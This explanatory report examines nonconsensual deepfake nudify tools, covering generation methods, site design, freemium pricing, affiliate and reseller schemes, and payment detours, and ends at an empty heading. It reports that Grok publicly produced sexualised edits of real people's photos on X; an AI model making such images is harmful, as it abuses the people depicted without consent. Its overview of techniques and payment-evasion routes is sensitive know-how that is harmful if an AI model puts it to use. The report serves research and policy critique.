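# Nonconsensual deepfake tools: how product design and commercial incentives make misuse easy

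## What nonconsensual deepfake tools are and how they became easy to use

A nonconsensual deepfake tool is a consumer product that can turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a nude or sexual image without that person's consent. Some are websites that openly advertise "undressing". Others are face-swap and photo-editing apps sold for entertainment, or image editors built into social networks. More broadly, a deepfake is any image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not.

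The images are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Synthetic NCII is NCII generated or altered with AI. Newspapers often call it "deepfake pornography." *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) avoids that phrase because, as activists have objected, "pornography" implies that the person pictured consented.

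### Why consent is the test

Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, a study of twenty nudification websites, that nude imagery is not inherently abusive. An adult who uses such a site to make a synthetic nude of themselves wrongs nobody, but doing the same with a classmate's yearbook photo is abuse, even though the two output files might look much alike. This is a problem for product designers because an uploaded photo carries no record of what its subject agreed to. Even if the classmate was happy for the photo to appear in the yearbook, that is not consent to a synthetic nude.

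Researchers also have difficulty establishing whether the person in an image consented. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made in public on the social network X. The researchers could not ask the people depicted, so they used the grammar of each request as a proxy for consent. In 1,469 of 1,526 confirmed cases, the requester wrote about the person depicted as somebody else, and in the other 57 the requester wrote as if the photo were their own. The proxy is sensible, though the researchers concede that it cannot settle any single case.

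Nudity is also a poor test, because it leaves out many of the images people ask for. The definition in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based charity, covers semi-nude and sexually explicit images as well as nude ones, but even that may be too narrow. Only 42% of the Grok cases involved removing clothes or otherwise adding nudity, and many of the rest changed an outfit, a fabric or a pose. What counts as "intimate" is open to argument, and three of the researchers disagreed about some of the 200 conversations they all labelled. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) requires a nude or semi-nude subject, so a count using its definition would leave out some images that Fontana and colleagues include.

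Even unrealistic deepfakes can cause serious harm. Face swaps in the 2010s were often crude, but Ding and colleagues describe them as extremely harmful to the women depicted. In 2019, the law professor Danielle Citron told VICE about a victim who felt as if thousands of people had seen her naked and her body were no longer her own. An "AI-generated" label addresses the deception but not most of this harm, because viewers still see the image.

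### Four ways to make the image

**Inpainting** replaces a selected region of a picture with newly generated content. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) compares it to filling in the blanks in a sentence. Nudify tools are sites, apps or bots offered for producing nude or sexual images from a photo of a clothed person. The software locates the clothes, masks them and uses inpainting to add a body that fits the pose. It has no information about the person's real body, so the result is a guess based on its training pictures. For example, the creator of an early program called DeepNude trained it on more than 10,000 nude photos of women, and when journalists gave it a photo of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva. The user only has to supply one photo and press a button, because the developer has already done the skilled work.

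**Face swapping** places one person's face on the body in another image or video. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) explains the open-source method of 2017, which used two neural networks that shared a first half, the encoder. The encoder compresses any face into a short numerical description. Each person has a separate second half, a decoder, which rebuilds that person's face from the description. To make a swap, the software encodes the performer's face from a video frame and passes the description to the victim's decoder, which draws the victim's face with the performer's expression and angle. Each decoder works for only one face, so each new victim required new training and many photos. Newer methods transfer a person's identity while adjusting to the lighting of the scene, and ISD found that one uploaded picture is enough for most current tools. The user also needs an image or video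 to put the face into.

With **instruction-based editing**, the user uploads a photo and tells a general image model in words what to change. The model doesn't have to be built for undressing people. Researchers have found pornography and NCII in the large web-scraped datasets that developers use for training, and a model can learn to draw naked bodies from them. The user only needs to be able to write, and the requests can look ordinary, because online fashion shops also want the same software to change clothes. Whether an edit is abusive depends on whose photo it is and how the result affects the person in it.

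**Adapting a downloadable model** is the most demanding method for the user. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small, chosen set of pictures, here of one person, until the model can draw that person in any situation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduced the computing power this takes by leaving the original model unchanged and training only some small added blocks of numbers. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this requires as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes, and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end home computer can have. The user must also know how to set up and run the software.

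But only one person has to do that work, because everyone else can download the result. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 such likeness models on two public repositories, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined closely, 96% depicted women, and the subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. They used names, tags and descriptions to count models that can reproduce a real person, and generated no images for ethical reasons. Many of the descriptions, though not all, indicated a sexual purpose. The developer's filters also don't apply to a model running on someone's own computer, which is one reason people still use this route although the other three are easier.

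### How the effort fell

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Amsterdam security company Deeptrace, dates the beginning of deepfakes to 2 November 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Members gathered the pictures and trained the models themselves, which then took hundreds of images and days of processing. In January 2018 some of them released a program with an ordinary interface, and VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* describes a rush of home-made videos "with varying success". Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the code was already public and members moved to other communities.

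The victims in those years were almost all famous. Ajder and colleagues found that 99% of the subjects on the five largest deepfake pornography sites worked in entertainment. Fans' interest explains much of that, but the method also needed hundreds of photos, so it worked best on people whom the press photographed every day. In 2019, one commercial service that did all the technical work for its customers still required 250 photos of the subject and two days of processing.

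DeepNude, released on 23 June 2019, made a fake nude image of a woman from one photo in 30 seconds. VICE's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reported that it installed like any other Windows application. The free version covered the image with a large watermark, which a $50 version replaced with a small "FAKE" stamp that would have been easy to crop out. The results were uneven, and the program could fail entirely on photos with odd angles or lighting. Its creators reported 95,464 active users in June, most of whom probably used it within a day of VICE's article. They then withdrew it, writing that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high," according to BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

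The anonymous programmer behind DeepNude told VICE that somebody else would build the same thing within a year. He was roughly correct, partly because of his own program. Copies kept circulating, two new services soon offered a supposedly improved version from $1 a photo, and in July the creators sold the original to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. He also argued that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials. That may be true, but it's a weak defence, because most people with a passing impulse never put in those hours, and DeepNude appealed to users because they didn't have to.

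Other kinds of deepfake remained hard for novices to make for some years. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) gave university students two hours to make a video of a consenting member of the research team speaking a harmless sentence. With a free choice of tools, 9 of 39 managed to fake both picture and sound. Given tools and tutorials, 17 of 29 did. Human examiners flagged every video as fake or suspicious. The second group were returning participants from the first, so practice and keenness probably account for part of the improvement. But pilot participants had struggled most with finding the right tool, and a business can solve that problem for its customers.

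Businesses did so on a large scale in 2023. Stable Diffusion, released the previous year, was a free, downloadable diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, a report by the analysis company Graphika, counted 34 providers of synthetic NCII whose websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Lakatos considered open diffusion models the main cause. They let many more sellers produce photorealistic images cheaply, and they spared customers the slow and sometimes expensive work of running a model at home. The 24 million figure, an estimate from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, includes curious visitors as well as customers and does not measure how many images were made. It does show that the activity had spread beyond specialist forums. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual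 nude generators had another banner year*, the change for victims in 2023 was that a single photo and an internet connection were now enough to target anyone.

Prices fell along with the effort required. Gibson and colleagues compare the average of $87.50 that forum members charged for a commissioned deepfake video with an average of $0.64 on the nudification sites they studied. The comparison somewhat overstates the drop, since the first price is for a custom video and the second is usually for a still image, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

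By 2025 and 2026, people no longer needed a specialised tool to make these images. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's reporting that people had used general assistants, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to edit images of women to show them in bikinis. In December 2025, xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images on X. Within weeks, users had produced sexualised pictures of real people, and one campaign group estimated that there were millions.

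### Three product families and four steps

Current products fall into three types. Nudify tools are built and advertised for making synthetic NCII; ISD found 181 such websites in March 2026, with a combined total of about 40 million visitors a month. Dual-use apps are sold for harmless purposes but can also be used to make synthetic NCII. ISD's examples include face-swap tools, video generators that animate a photo, general image editors and the clothes-changing software that the fashion trade uses. The third type is image editors built into social networks, and the main example is Grok on X.

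The boundary between these tools and other image software is not always clear. ISD found general editing and face-swap tools in articles on "how to undress" people, although they were not mainly made for that, so a dual-use app can become known for this use without any change to its code. Services that generate adult images or AI "companions" are also hard to classify. A later Graphika report, *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), excludes them because they do not necessarily use pictures of real people. ISD also excludes them but notes that some of the adult generators accept uploaded pictures of real people.

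What the families have in common is easier to see by looking at the work they save. Fontana and colleagues break the older way of producing synthetic NCII into four steps. An abuser had to:

1. get hold of a capable tool, such as a nudify app or a fine-tuned model;
2. find photos of the victim and upload them;
3. generate the image in private;
4. distribute it separately, on some public channel.

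An abuser had to get a tool, collect pictures of the target, generate the deepfake and share it. Each step took effort and could fail, for example if an app store refused the app or a platform deleted the post. In 2017, nearly all the labour was in the first three steps. A member of the Reddit forum had to build the tool, collect hundreds of pictures and wait for days. Nudify sites reduced those steps to a web search, one upload and a wait of less than a minute, and left sharing to the customer. Some dual-use apps shorten the first step further, since the abuser may already have the app on their phone for other reasons.

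On X, the four steps became one. Grok is built into the network, and the victim has often already posted her photo there. A user replies to the photo with a request, and Grok publishes the edited picture in the same thread, where her followers can see it. Fontana and colleagues particularly emphasize that users no longer make a separate decision to publish an image after creating it.

One weakness of the scheme is that it treats distribution as the last step, when much of this abuse never gets that far. Someone may make an image and keep it, or use it only as a threat, and Ding and colleagues count these as abuse too. If an image stays on the abuser's phone, a product's design can hinder the abuse only during the first three steps.

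## How a nudify website works, from landing page to finished image

A nudify website takes a customer from a search result to a finished image in a few screens. Gibson and colleagues made the first systematic record of those screens when they visited 20 popular sites in July 2024. Campaigners, regulators and journalists have since repeated parts of that study on other sites.

### Recording the screens without using the product

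The researchers took site names from campaign groups' lists and, much as a customer would, searched Google for articles ranking the "top" nudifying apps. They stopped when they found no new names in further articles. Their sample had 24 sites, four of which had gone offline by July.

They then used the walkthrough method, a procedure for studying apps that Light, Burgess and Duguay published in 2018. A researcher goes through a product slowly, taking screenshots and notes, in three stages. Entry runs from the first page to registration and the terms of service. Everyday use covers the features and what they cost. Exit includes deleting the account and finding out what happens to the data.

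Two researchers separately coded the first ten sites, and one of them coded the other ten alone. On the shared ten, their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.88 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is high, but many of the codes recorded plain facts on which two careful people should agree, such as whether an age prompt appeared.

The larger limitation is that the researchers uploaded no photos. They thought it unethical to give a picture of any real person, even a stock photo or a picture of themselves, to operators who might misuse it. Their study therefore records what the sites advertised, but it can't show whether the software worked or whether a site would have refused a particular photo after upload. They also browsed from a part of the United States with no age-verification law, so visitors elsewhere may have seen different screens.

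Offlimits (2025), a Dutch hotline for online abuse, filled some of this gap. Its staff took ten sites from the top of the ranking pages and uploaded portraits they had made with ChatGPT, so the test exposed no real person.

### The landing page

Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 19 specialised in undressing women. Seventeen opened with pictures of women in various states of nudity, and none of the pictures showed a man's face. The text on 14 sites mentioned only women or girls as people to undress, and two sites used phrases such as "your girlfriend".

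The technology may explain some of this, since the models, like DeepNude, seem to have been trained mostly on pictures of women. Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, reports on a study by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia Journalism School. All 29 apps in the study could make explicit images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The others added female anatomy to photos of men. One app labelled its feature for men "gay section", a name that makes sense only if the operator assumed that every customer was male.

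Williams started from 101 candidates and removed, among others, those that did not seem to exist mainly for making NCII. For ethical and legal reasons, she also removed apps that did not require users or subjects to be adults. The 29 she kept were therefore the more careful end of the market, at least in their stated rules.

A site might first check the visitor's age. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, 14 asked whether the visitor was 18 or older, and the visitor only had to click a button to confirm it. Seven asked as the page loaded. The other seven asked later, such as at login or purchase, and five of those had already shown nude pictures, some of them blurred. Six sites never asked, and the landing page of one showed fabricated pictures of celebrities in sexual acts alongside false news stories about them.

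Since 25 July 2025, British law has required sites that host pornography to use robust age checks. On 1 April 2026, ISD could reach 163 of the 181 sites in its survey from the United Kingdom. Two of them verified that the visitor was an adult, 61 had a prompt on which the visitor clicked "yes", and 100 had no age check. The share of sites with any prompt is lower than in 2024, but that doesn't prove a decline, because ISD's list was much longer and included face-swap tools and general editors, whose operators may not consider them adult sites. The count of reachable sites also leaves out any operator that responded to the law by blocking British visitors. Ofcom, the British regulator, fined one company £50,000 for its lack of age checks even though it had blocked them.

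Operators can add real checks when they have a reason to. eSafety (2026), Australia's online safety regulator, reports that three widely used services withdrew from the country in late 2025 after it took action against them. The services returned under a new owner with mandatory age assurance.

In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial nudify app on photos of their classmates. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of AI incidents involving children, argues that controls on the user could not have helped in this case, because the girls depicted never used the app. That seems too strong, since the users were schoolchildren and a working age check might have stopped some of them. But the argument holds for adults, because a man of 30 can prove his age and then upload a photo of a colleague.

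### The upload

Ten of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied let visitors browse without logging in until they tried to pay or generate an image. Four required no login. Twelve accepted a Google account, so registering took a click or two. Nine of the ten sites that Offlimits tested a year later required a login, but an email address or a Google account was enough.

A login that requires only an email address does little to protect people, because anyone can open a new email account in a minute. In principle, a login could let the operator ban a customer who uploaded somebody else's photo, and it could leave a record for the police.

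On the next screen the user uploads a photo, and one is enough. Any online business tries to remove steps, so an operator needs no sinister reason to ask for only one, but the single upload matters most to customers who don't have the subject's cooperation. A woman editing her own picture could easily supply five photos or take a new one on camera, while a person targeting a classmate may have only what the classmate has posted. Because one photo is enough, that person can make the image without the classmate finding out.

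Only seven of the 20 sites required the person in the photo to be an adult, and all seven put the rule in the terms of service, where few customers would read it. When Offlimits staff uploaded an AI-generated picture of a minor to the ten sites they tested, a few displayed a refusal, but most did not. Those refusals show that some operators already inspect the photos they receive. Software can estimate a person's apparent age from a photo, though not reliably, but it cannot tell whether the person consented.

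### The menu

Eighteen of the 20 sites offered automatic undressing. Of the other two, one did face swaps, and one passed the photo to a human "expert" who used AI tools offline. Most did more than remove clothes:

- Nine sites could place the person in a sexual scene, which the customer picked from a list of acts.
- Five could change her clothes, for instance to lingerie.
- Seven let the customer alter the picture or the person in some other way, such as her weight, her apparent age within adulthood, or the size of her breasts.

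Three of the ten sites Offlimits examined also had settings for the body. The marketing promises to show what is under the clothes, but a customer who chooses the breast size is clearly ordering an invented body. This doesn't help the person depicted, because other people who see the picture don't see the settings.

With a menu, the customer doesn't have to write a request, as he would with instruction-based editing, or risk the developer refusing certain words. He needs no skill with prompts, and he may come across options he hadn't considered when he arrived. The menu also weakens any claim by the operator that customers misuse a neutral tool, because an operator who lists an act must foresee that a customer will choose it.

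Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that nudify services people had used against schoolchildren advertised undressing "any girl" and included "schoolgirl" among their options.

Operators can also choose to limit what their sites produce. One of the ten sites that Offlimits staff tested, a general photo editor from a company in China, returned an error when they asked for nudity. The limit was weak, because the site still produced pictures of people in underwear.

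Five of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied also offered sexual images of invented people, which require no photo. One of the five offered these only in anime style. Someone who just wanted an explicit picture could use this feature without involving anyone else, so uploading a photo adds the likeness of a particular person.

### The result, and leaving the site

The image often takes a few minutes to generate. Offlimits found a queue on many sites, and one showed a non-paying user that 125 other jobs were ahead of his. Free results are usually limited or degraded, and payment removes the limits.

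Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, four sold the ability to save past images and two sold the ability to delete them. Williams found a privacy policy on 28 of the 29 apps. In these policies, operators typically promised to store the generated images only for a limited time, or to delete them once the customer had downloaded them. Bernard finds this somewhat ironic, since the product invades someone else's privacy. Gibson and colleagues found no information on any of the 20 sites about what happened to the original photos.

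The researchers created accounts on 17 sites and could delete only one account. They had not used the accounts to make anything, so a deletion option may appear later for real customers. Cheap websites are also often poorly maintained, so a missing delete button isn't strong evidence of bad intent.

Almost half of the apps in Williams's study had a procedure for takedown requests, and some of these procedures were explicitly for images made without the subject's consent. This is the only feature in either study that serves the person depicted. To use it, she has to know that the image exists and which site made it, and the operator can delete only its own copy.

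### The consent checkbox

Ten of the 20 sites mentioned that the customer needed the consent of the person in the photo. Seven showed this rule on a screen that customers pass through, either with the age prompt or just before generating the image. Three included it only in the terms of service. The rule was often a single sentence, such as "You can't use others photos without their permission". The other ten sites did not mention consent, even in their terms.

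Offlimits found that none of the ten sites it examined required customers to state, when uploading a photo, that it showed themselves or someone who had agreed. Some warned customers that they were responsible for the photos and must not use photos of people who had not consented, but none checked for consent. By 2 December 2026, when a European Union ban on such systems took effect, checkboxes and pop-ups had become the main way the most-visited sites appeared to address the law, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Offlimits and Mantzarlis did not look at the same group of sites, so this doesn't establish that operators added the boxes because of the ban.

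A checkbox lets the customer answer for the woman in the photo, who doesn't know that anyone has asked. The EU rule depends on whether she gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The customer wants the picture and can get it by clicking, which is a reason to lie, so a tick is at best an unreliable report that she consented.

The warning and tick box may still do some good. Williams found the phrase "creative expression and storytelling" in the apps' marketing, and she connects this to earlier research in which abusers often did not recognise their behaviour as harmful. A blunt warning might make a few such people pause, and a tick might help a prosecutor show that a customer knew the rule. However, none of these studies measured whether a warning deters anyone. The benefit to the operator is more certain, because the warning shifts blame to the customer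 and costs almost nothing.

Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested whether the sites enforced the conditions in the boxes. They gave ten sites a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began the undressing without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since nobody existed who could have consented, those eight sites can't have required evidence of consent before they started. An operator might still have a hidden check that applies only to real faces. An outsider can't rule this out, so Mantzarlis wants regulators either to see how the sites process uploads or to give testers legal protection to use real photos that people have donated.

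### The defence of consensual use

Adults can use these sites on their own photos, or on a partner's with the partner's agreement, and people who promote the tools like to mention this. ISD found articles that ranked the best apps for undressing women, then added that ethical users would upload only pictures of themselves or of people who had given explicit permission. Inman Grant has said that she struggles to see any positive use case, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. Gibson and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the sites are designed for consensual use.

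The interfaces are poorly suited to that purpose. The marketing implies that the typical customer is a man, but if he uploaded his own photo, 17 of the 29 apps Williams studied would give him a picture of himself with a woman's body. A woman who came to edit her own photo would find a page written mostly for other people who want to edit photos of women. ISD also found sites that advertised undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends", and former partners seem unlikely to give the agreement that such a service depends on.

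Nudify sites fail even consenting couples, who are the best case for the defence and for whom the phrase "your girlfriend" could be innocent. The girlfriend has no screen on which to agree and no way to withdraw consent later. She usually can't find out who has her photo either, because most of the ten sites Offlimits examined gave no information about the company behind them. These omissions matter because people who consent to a sexual picture have strong reasons to care where it goes.

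This evidence has two limits. Both studies sampled tools that people promote for undressing others, and Williams removed apps that did not seem to be mainly for NCII, so both may have missed a service that really was for consenting adults. Also, an interface is evidence of which customers an operator had in mind, but we can't tell from it what share of them had permission, and neither study tried to measure that.

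A site for consenting users would have to make the person in the photo prove who she was and agree to the particular picture. It would also have to let her withdraw and have everything deleted by a company with a name and address. Parts of this already exist in the legal sex industry. Gibson and colleagues point to American producers, who must keep identity documents for their performers, and to OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult content, which compares the faces in uploads with verified identities. They found no such safeguards on any of the 20 sites. They also warn that these checks leave a company holding sensitive identity records, and consider it an open research question whether anyone can verify consent both reliably and privately.

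## How nudify sites earn money and pay users to bring in others

All 20 nudify sites that Gibson and colleagues studied in July 2024 were businesses. Most used freemium pricing, giving away a limited or degraded result and charging for the full one. Operators need to turn visitors into paying customers and want those customers to promote the sites, which explains much of how the sites look and work.

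### The free result

Fourteen of the 20 sites offered something free. Eight let visitors make a nude image from a photo without paying, but blurred the result or put a large watermark over it. Four others let visitors change the clothing in a photo for free, and two offered free image generation.

Blurring the picture is an effective way to sell it. By the time the visitor sees the blurred version, he has chosen a person, uploaded her photo and waited, and the software has already generated the nude image. He pays only to remove an effect that the operator added. DeepNude used its watermark in much the same way in 2019. The picture is worth money mainly because it seems to show a particular woman.

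The woman pictured can be harmed before anybody pays, because someone can still show around a blurred sexual picture with her face on it or use it as a threat. A free trial requires no bank card, so it is open to schoolchildren who have no card and to people who would hesitate to spend money or leave a payment record.

Some operators instead put the paywall after a milder edit. One site changed clothes for free but reserved undressing, and pictures without a watermark, for its third tier. Visitors who tried the free edit had already uploaded a photo before they had to pay.

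Sites may have started giving away more free results since 2024. ISD found in March 2026 that sites typically gave away one to five images, and in the December 2026 test by Mantzarlis and a colleague, most sites showed a nude result for free. Part of the difference may come from the methods, since Gibson and colleagues relied on what the sites advertised. If the change is real, competition is a likely cause, because a visitor who is asked to pay can now try well over a hundred other sites.

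### Credits, subscriptions and the price of an image

Many sites charge in their own currency. Patane found services selling coins, tokens, "gems" and, in one case, "desires". This practice, also used in mobile games, makes it harder to see what each picture costs and tends to leave customers with a balance they can't use elsewhere.

On 19 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, software did all the work, and the price lists followed three patterns.

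| What the customer buys | Sites | What a higher price adds | Average price per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers with different features | 8 | More functions, better quality, shorter waits, more images | $0.34 |
| Tiers with different amounts | 7 | More images and a discount on extra credits | $0.30 |
| One subscription for everything | 4 | Nothing, as there is one price (about $16 a month) | $0.35 |

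The remaining site, where a human "expert" did the editing, charged $20 a picture, and more for a more sexual one.

The cheapest paid plan on each of the 19 sites had a mean price of $0.31 an image, with a range from $0.06 to $1.00. A set of 1,000 images would therefore cost $310 at the mean price and $60 at the lowest. The lowest price may be even less, because Gibson and colleagues also describe a $15 monthly plan that included 900 images, or less than two cents each. These are posted prices, since the researchers bought nothing, and the mean counts small and popular sites equally.

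The price per image is also a poor guide to what a customer spends. The cheapest plans cost between $1 and $30 a month, so someone who wants a single picture has to pay that much and usually has images left over. The next picture costs him nothing extra, which gives a person who paid to target one woman a small incentive to upload a photo of a second one before the month ends. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but subscriptions to harmless products work this way, and I can't see why these would differ.

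Prices hardly changed in the next two years. In 2026 ISD found that credits cost $0.10 to $0.50 per image and monthly subscriptions mostly cost $9.99 to $19.99. ISD also writes that some services charge "as little as $1 per picture", which doesn't fit the ten-cent figure. The $1 figure may reflect the smallest purchase a customer can make, or pictures that use several credits. The product has changed more than the price. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that a growing number of sites can turn a single photo into a short explicit video.

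Sites also charge for better service. Of the 20 in the 2024 study, ten sold a better place in the queue, eight sold faster generation, seven sold higher quality, and four gave subscribers early access to new features. The operator decides how long non-paying visitors wait, so a long wait can be a way to sell upgrades as well as a result of limited computing power.

Seven sites put a watermark on their pictures and removed it only for customers on the most expensive tier. A visible mark shows viewers that software made the image. Gibson and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use such marks to identify which sites produce the most reported abuse. Customers on that tier therefore get a picture that is more convincing and harder to trace.

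The other extra is a paid option to delete past images, which gives the customer more privacy. Gibson and colleagues call this "pay-for-privacy", after the companies that let people pay to avoid data collection. No site offered, at any price, to avoid storing the original photo, the file the woman in it would probably most want deleted.

### Credits for bringing in friends

Five of the 20 sites ran a referral programme open to every user. When a user brought in someone who created an account, he received a credit for two or three free images at whatever tier he had already bought, even if the new person paid nothing.

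At the mean price, that reward is worth between 60 and 95 cents to the user. It costs the operator less, because the operator provides only some computing time. In return, the operator gets a new account holder, referred by someone they may know.

Referral credits appeal only to people who want more pictures, and to earn them, users have to tell others what they are using. In a school year group or a workplace, those others often know the same women and girls. The credits may help the tools spread within such groups, but none of these studies tracked the people recruited.

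Some operators reward publicity as well as sign-ups. ISD found a few TikTok users, apparently genuine, who promoted particular tools and said they would receive free credits for each video they posted. They encouraged viewers to do the same, and the text on one video suggested uploading a photo of "your crush". One bot (an automated account) on the messaging app Telegram offered its users money for inviting others.

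### Affiliates who work for a share of sales

An affiliate programme pays promoters a share of the money that their recruits spend. Because affiliates earn money rather than referral credits, they can take part without having any interest in the pictures. Eight of the 20 sites had such a programme. Of the six that disclosed the share, one offered 25%, two offered 30%, two offered 40% and one offered 50%. These are advertised rates, and the researchers couldn't see the full terms because the operators chose whom to admit to the programmes.

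ISD found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it studied. The true number may be higher because the count came from an automated check of the sites' own page indexes, and several more sites mentioned such programmes in footers and policy pages. One large site ran its programme on standard software that legitimate online shops also use.

An operator can afford to give affiliates half of each sale only if a picture costs much less than half its price to make. The arrangement also shifts most of the risk to the affiliates, who post links on social media, coupon sites and pages designed to attract search traffic, and who lose their accounts if a platform bans them. The operator pays nothing until a customer buys, and can say with some truth that it didn't write the advertisement.

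Affiliates earn nothing from customers the site turns away. If an operator required proof of consent, it would therefore reduce its affiliates' income as well as its own, and they could send their traffic to a competitor that didn't require it. The sources contain no examples of affiliates switching sites for this reason, but sales commissions give many outsiders a financial interest in sites with few obstacles.

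### What a claim of $2.6 million would imply

One prominent site claims to have paid its affiliates more than $2.6 million, at commissions of up to 40%. If that is true, the customers they referred must have spent at least $6.5 million ($2.6 million ÷ 0.40). A lower commission rate would mean larger sales, for example $10.4 million at 25%. On sales of $6.5 million, the site would have kept $3.9 million after commissions, before covering its other costs. Sales to customers who found the site without an affiliate would be additional.

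The first number is the least reliable part of the calculation. It comes from the site's own recruiting material, where the operator has a reason to exaggerate, and Patane tried to verify it from public information but could not. Neither Patane nor ISD gives the period it covers, so it can't be converted into an annual income. The calculation also assumes that the whole sum was commission on sales, with no bonuses or flat fees.

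The same site pays affiliates weekly in USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the US dollar. Three of the eight programmes in the 2024 study also offered to pay in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency suits promoters who don't want to explain the income to a bank.

### Selling the model to other sites

Five of the 20 sites sold other businesses access to their image model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A buyer can build a website under a new name, pass each customer's photo to the original operator's model, and return the result as its own. Access cost $20 to $299 a month, with a mean of $92. Two of the five included API access in their cheapest plan. One sold custom watermarks that let resellers put their own brand on the pictures.

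The $299 plan was openly meant for resale. It came with an account manager, a marketing plan and permission to "resell our service using API". The most expensive subscription in the study, also $299, allowed 3,000 images, or about ten cents each. A reseller who sold all 3,000 at the mean price of $0.31 would take in $930 and have $259 left after paying the $299 fee and a 40% commission to affiliates ($372). This is a best case, as few new sites would sell every image, but the reseller would need no machine learning skills or computers of its own.

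Resale helps explain why there are so many nudify sites. It also means that there are fewer separate systems than sites, and that removing one site can leave the model behind it running for others. Gibson and colleagues worry that operators could hide behind a chain of resellers, and point out that the original operator has little control over how a reseller advertises. An operator could require consent in its own terms and still supply a site that never mentions consent.

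Some operators may not need to buy from a competitor. In 2026, Mantzarlis and his colleague found at least two sites that sent photos to a model the sites labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

ISD found individuals selling deepfakes, or access to the means of making them, on a smaller scale through Patreon, a site where fans pay creators.

### How the money reaches the site

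In 2024, cryptocurrency was the most widely accepted form of payment on the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied. Seventeen sites took it (16 according to another passage of the paper), and five of those accepted nothing else. Four gave a 10 to 20% discount for using it. Eight sites took PayPal, seven took credit cards, and one took "skins", decorative video-game items that a teenager without a bank card might own.

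ISD's automated scan of 181 sites in March 2026 found references to the payment companies Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. Visa branding appeared on 19 sites, Mastercard branding on 14 and mentions of cryptocurrency on 24. These counts don't establish that the sites rely mainly on conventional payments, because ISD did not check whether they could take payments through these companies. It found no evidence that the companies knew of any such use. The cryptocurrency count is also too low, because some payment services create a new address for each purchase, which a scan can't detect. ISD's list also covered a broader range of tools.

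ISD's researchers followed the payment pages of 28 of the busier sites by hand, without buying anything, and their findings explain the logos better. On some sites, customers who choose to pay by card see a familiar checkout page, but an intermediary takes the payment and passes the money on to the site as cryptocurrency. The known brand reassures customers, who don't have to understand cryptocurrency, and a card company would find it hard to connect the money with nudification. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites in 2025 and found that some accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech.

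At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's internal currency, which users can buy through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other payments within the app. When customers buy Stars through an app store, their card payment goes to the store, and they never give the bot a card number. Apple and Google prohibit apps that make nonconsensual nude images, but their payment systems indirectly support these services.

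The site with the most elaborate arrangement had more than a million estimated visitors a month. It accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and also recruited people it called "dealers" to take ordinary money. Customers sent money to a dealer's personal account on a service such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle or Revolut, and the dealer forwarded it to the site, presumably after taking a share. The operators recruited dealers with a public Google Form that advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month, but ISD could not see what dealers actually earned. The risk to dealers is clearer because the accounts are in their names.

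The companies that nudify sites list don't make the money easier to trace. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes sites that listed different companies but had very similar payment pages. Three out of four of these pages used the same image and title. ISD found that one of the busiest sites used one company to collect customers' money and another to provide the service.

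Gibson and colleagues see the dependence on payments as an opportunity, because a payment company could refuse to serve a site that has no safeguards. That is probably right for the sites that use cards and PayPal directly. The detours exist largely because payment companies do sometimes close accounts, and each detour weakens this pressure. But intermediaries take fees, and every unfamiliar step gives customers another chance to give up, which may be why operators still show a Visa logo.

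### What the sites earn altogether

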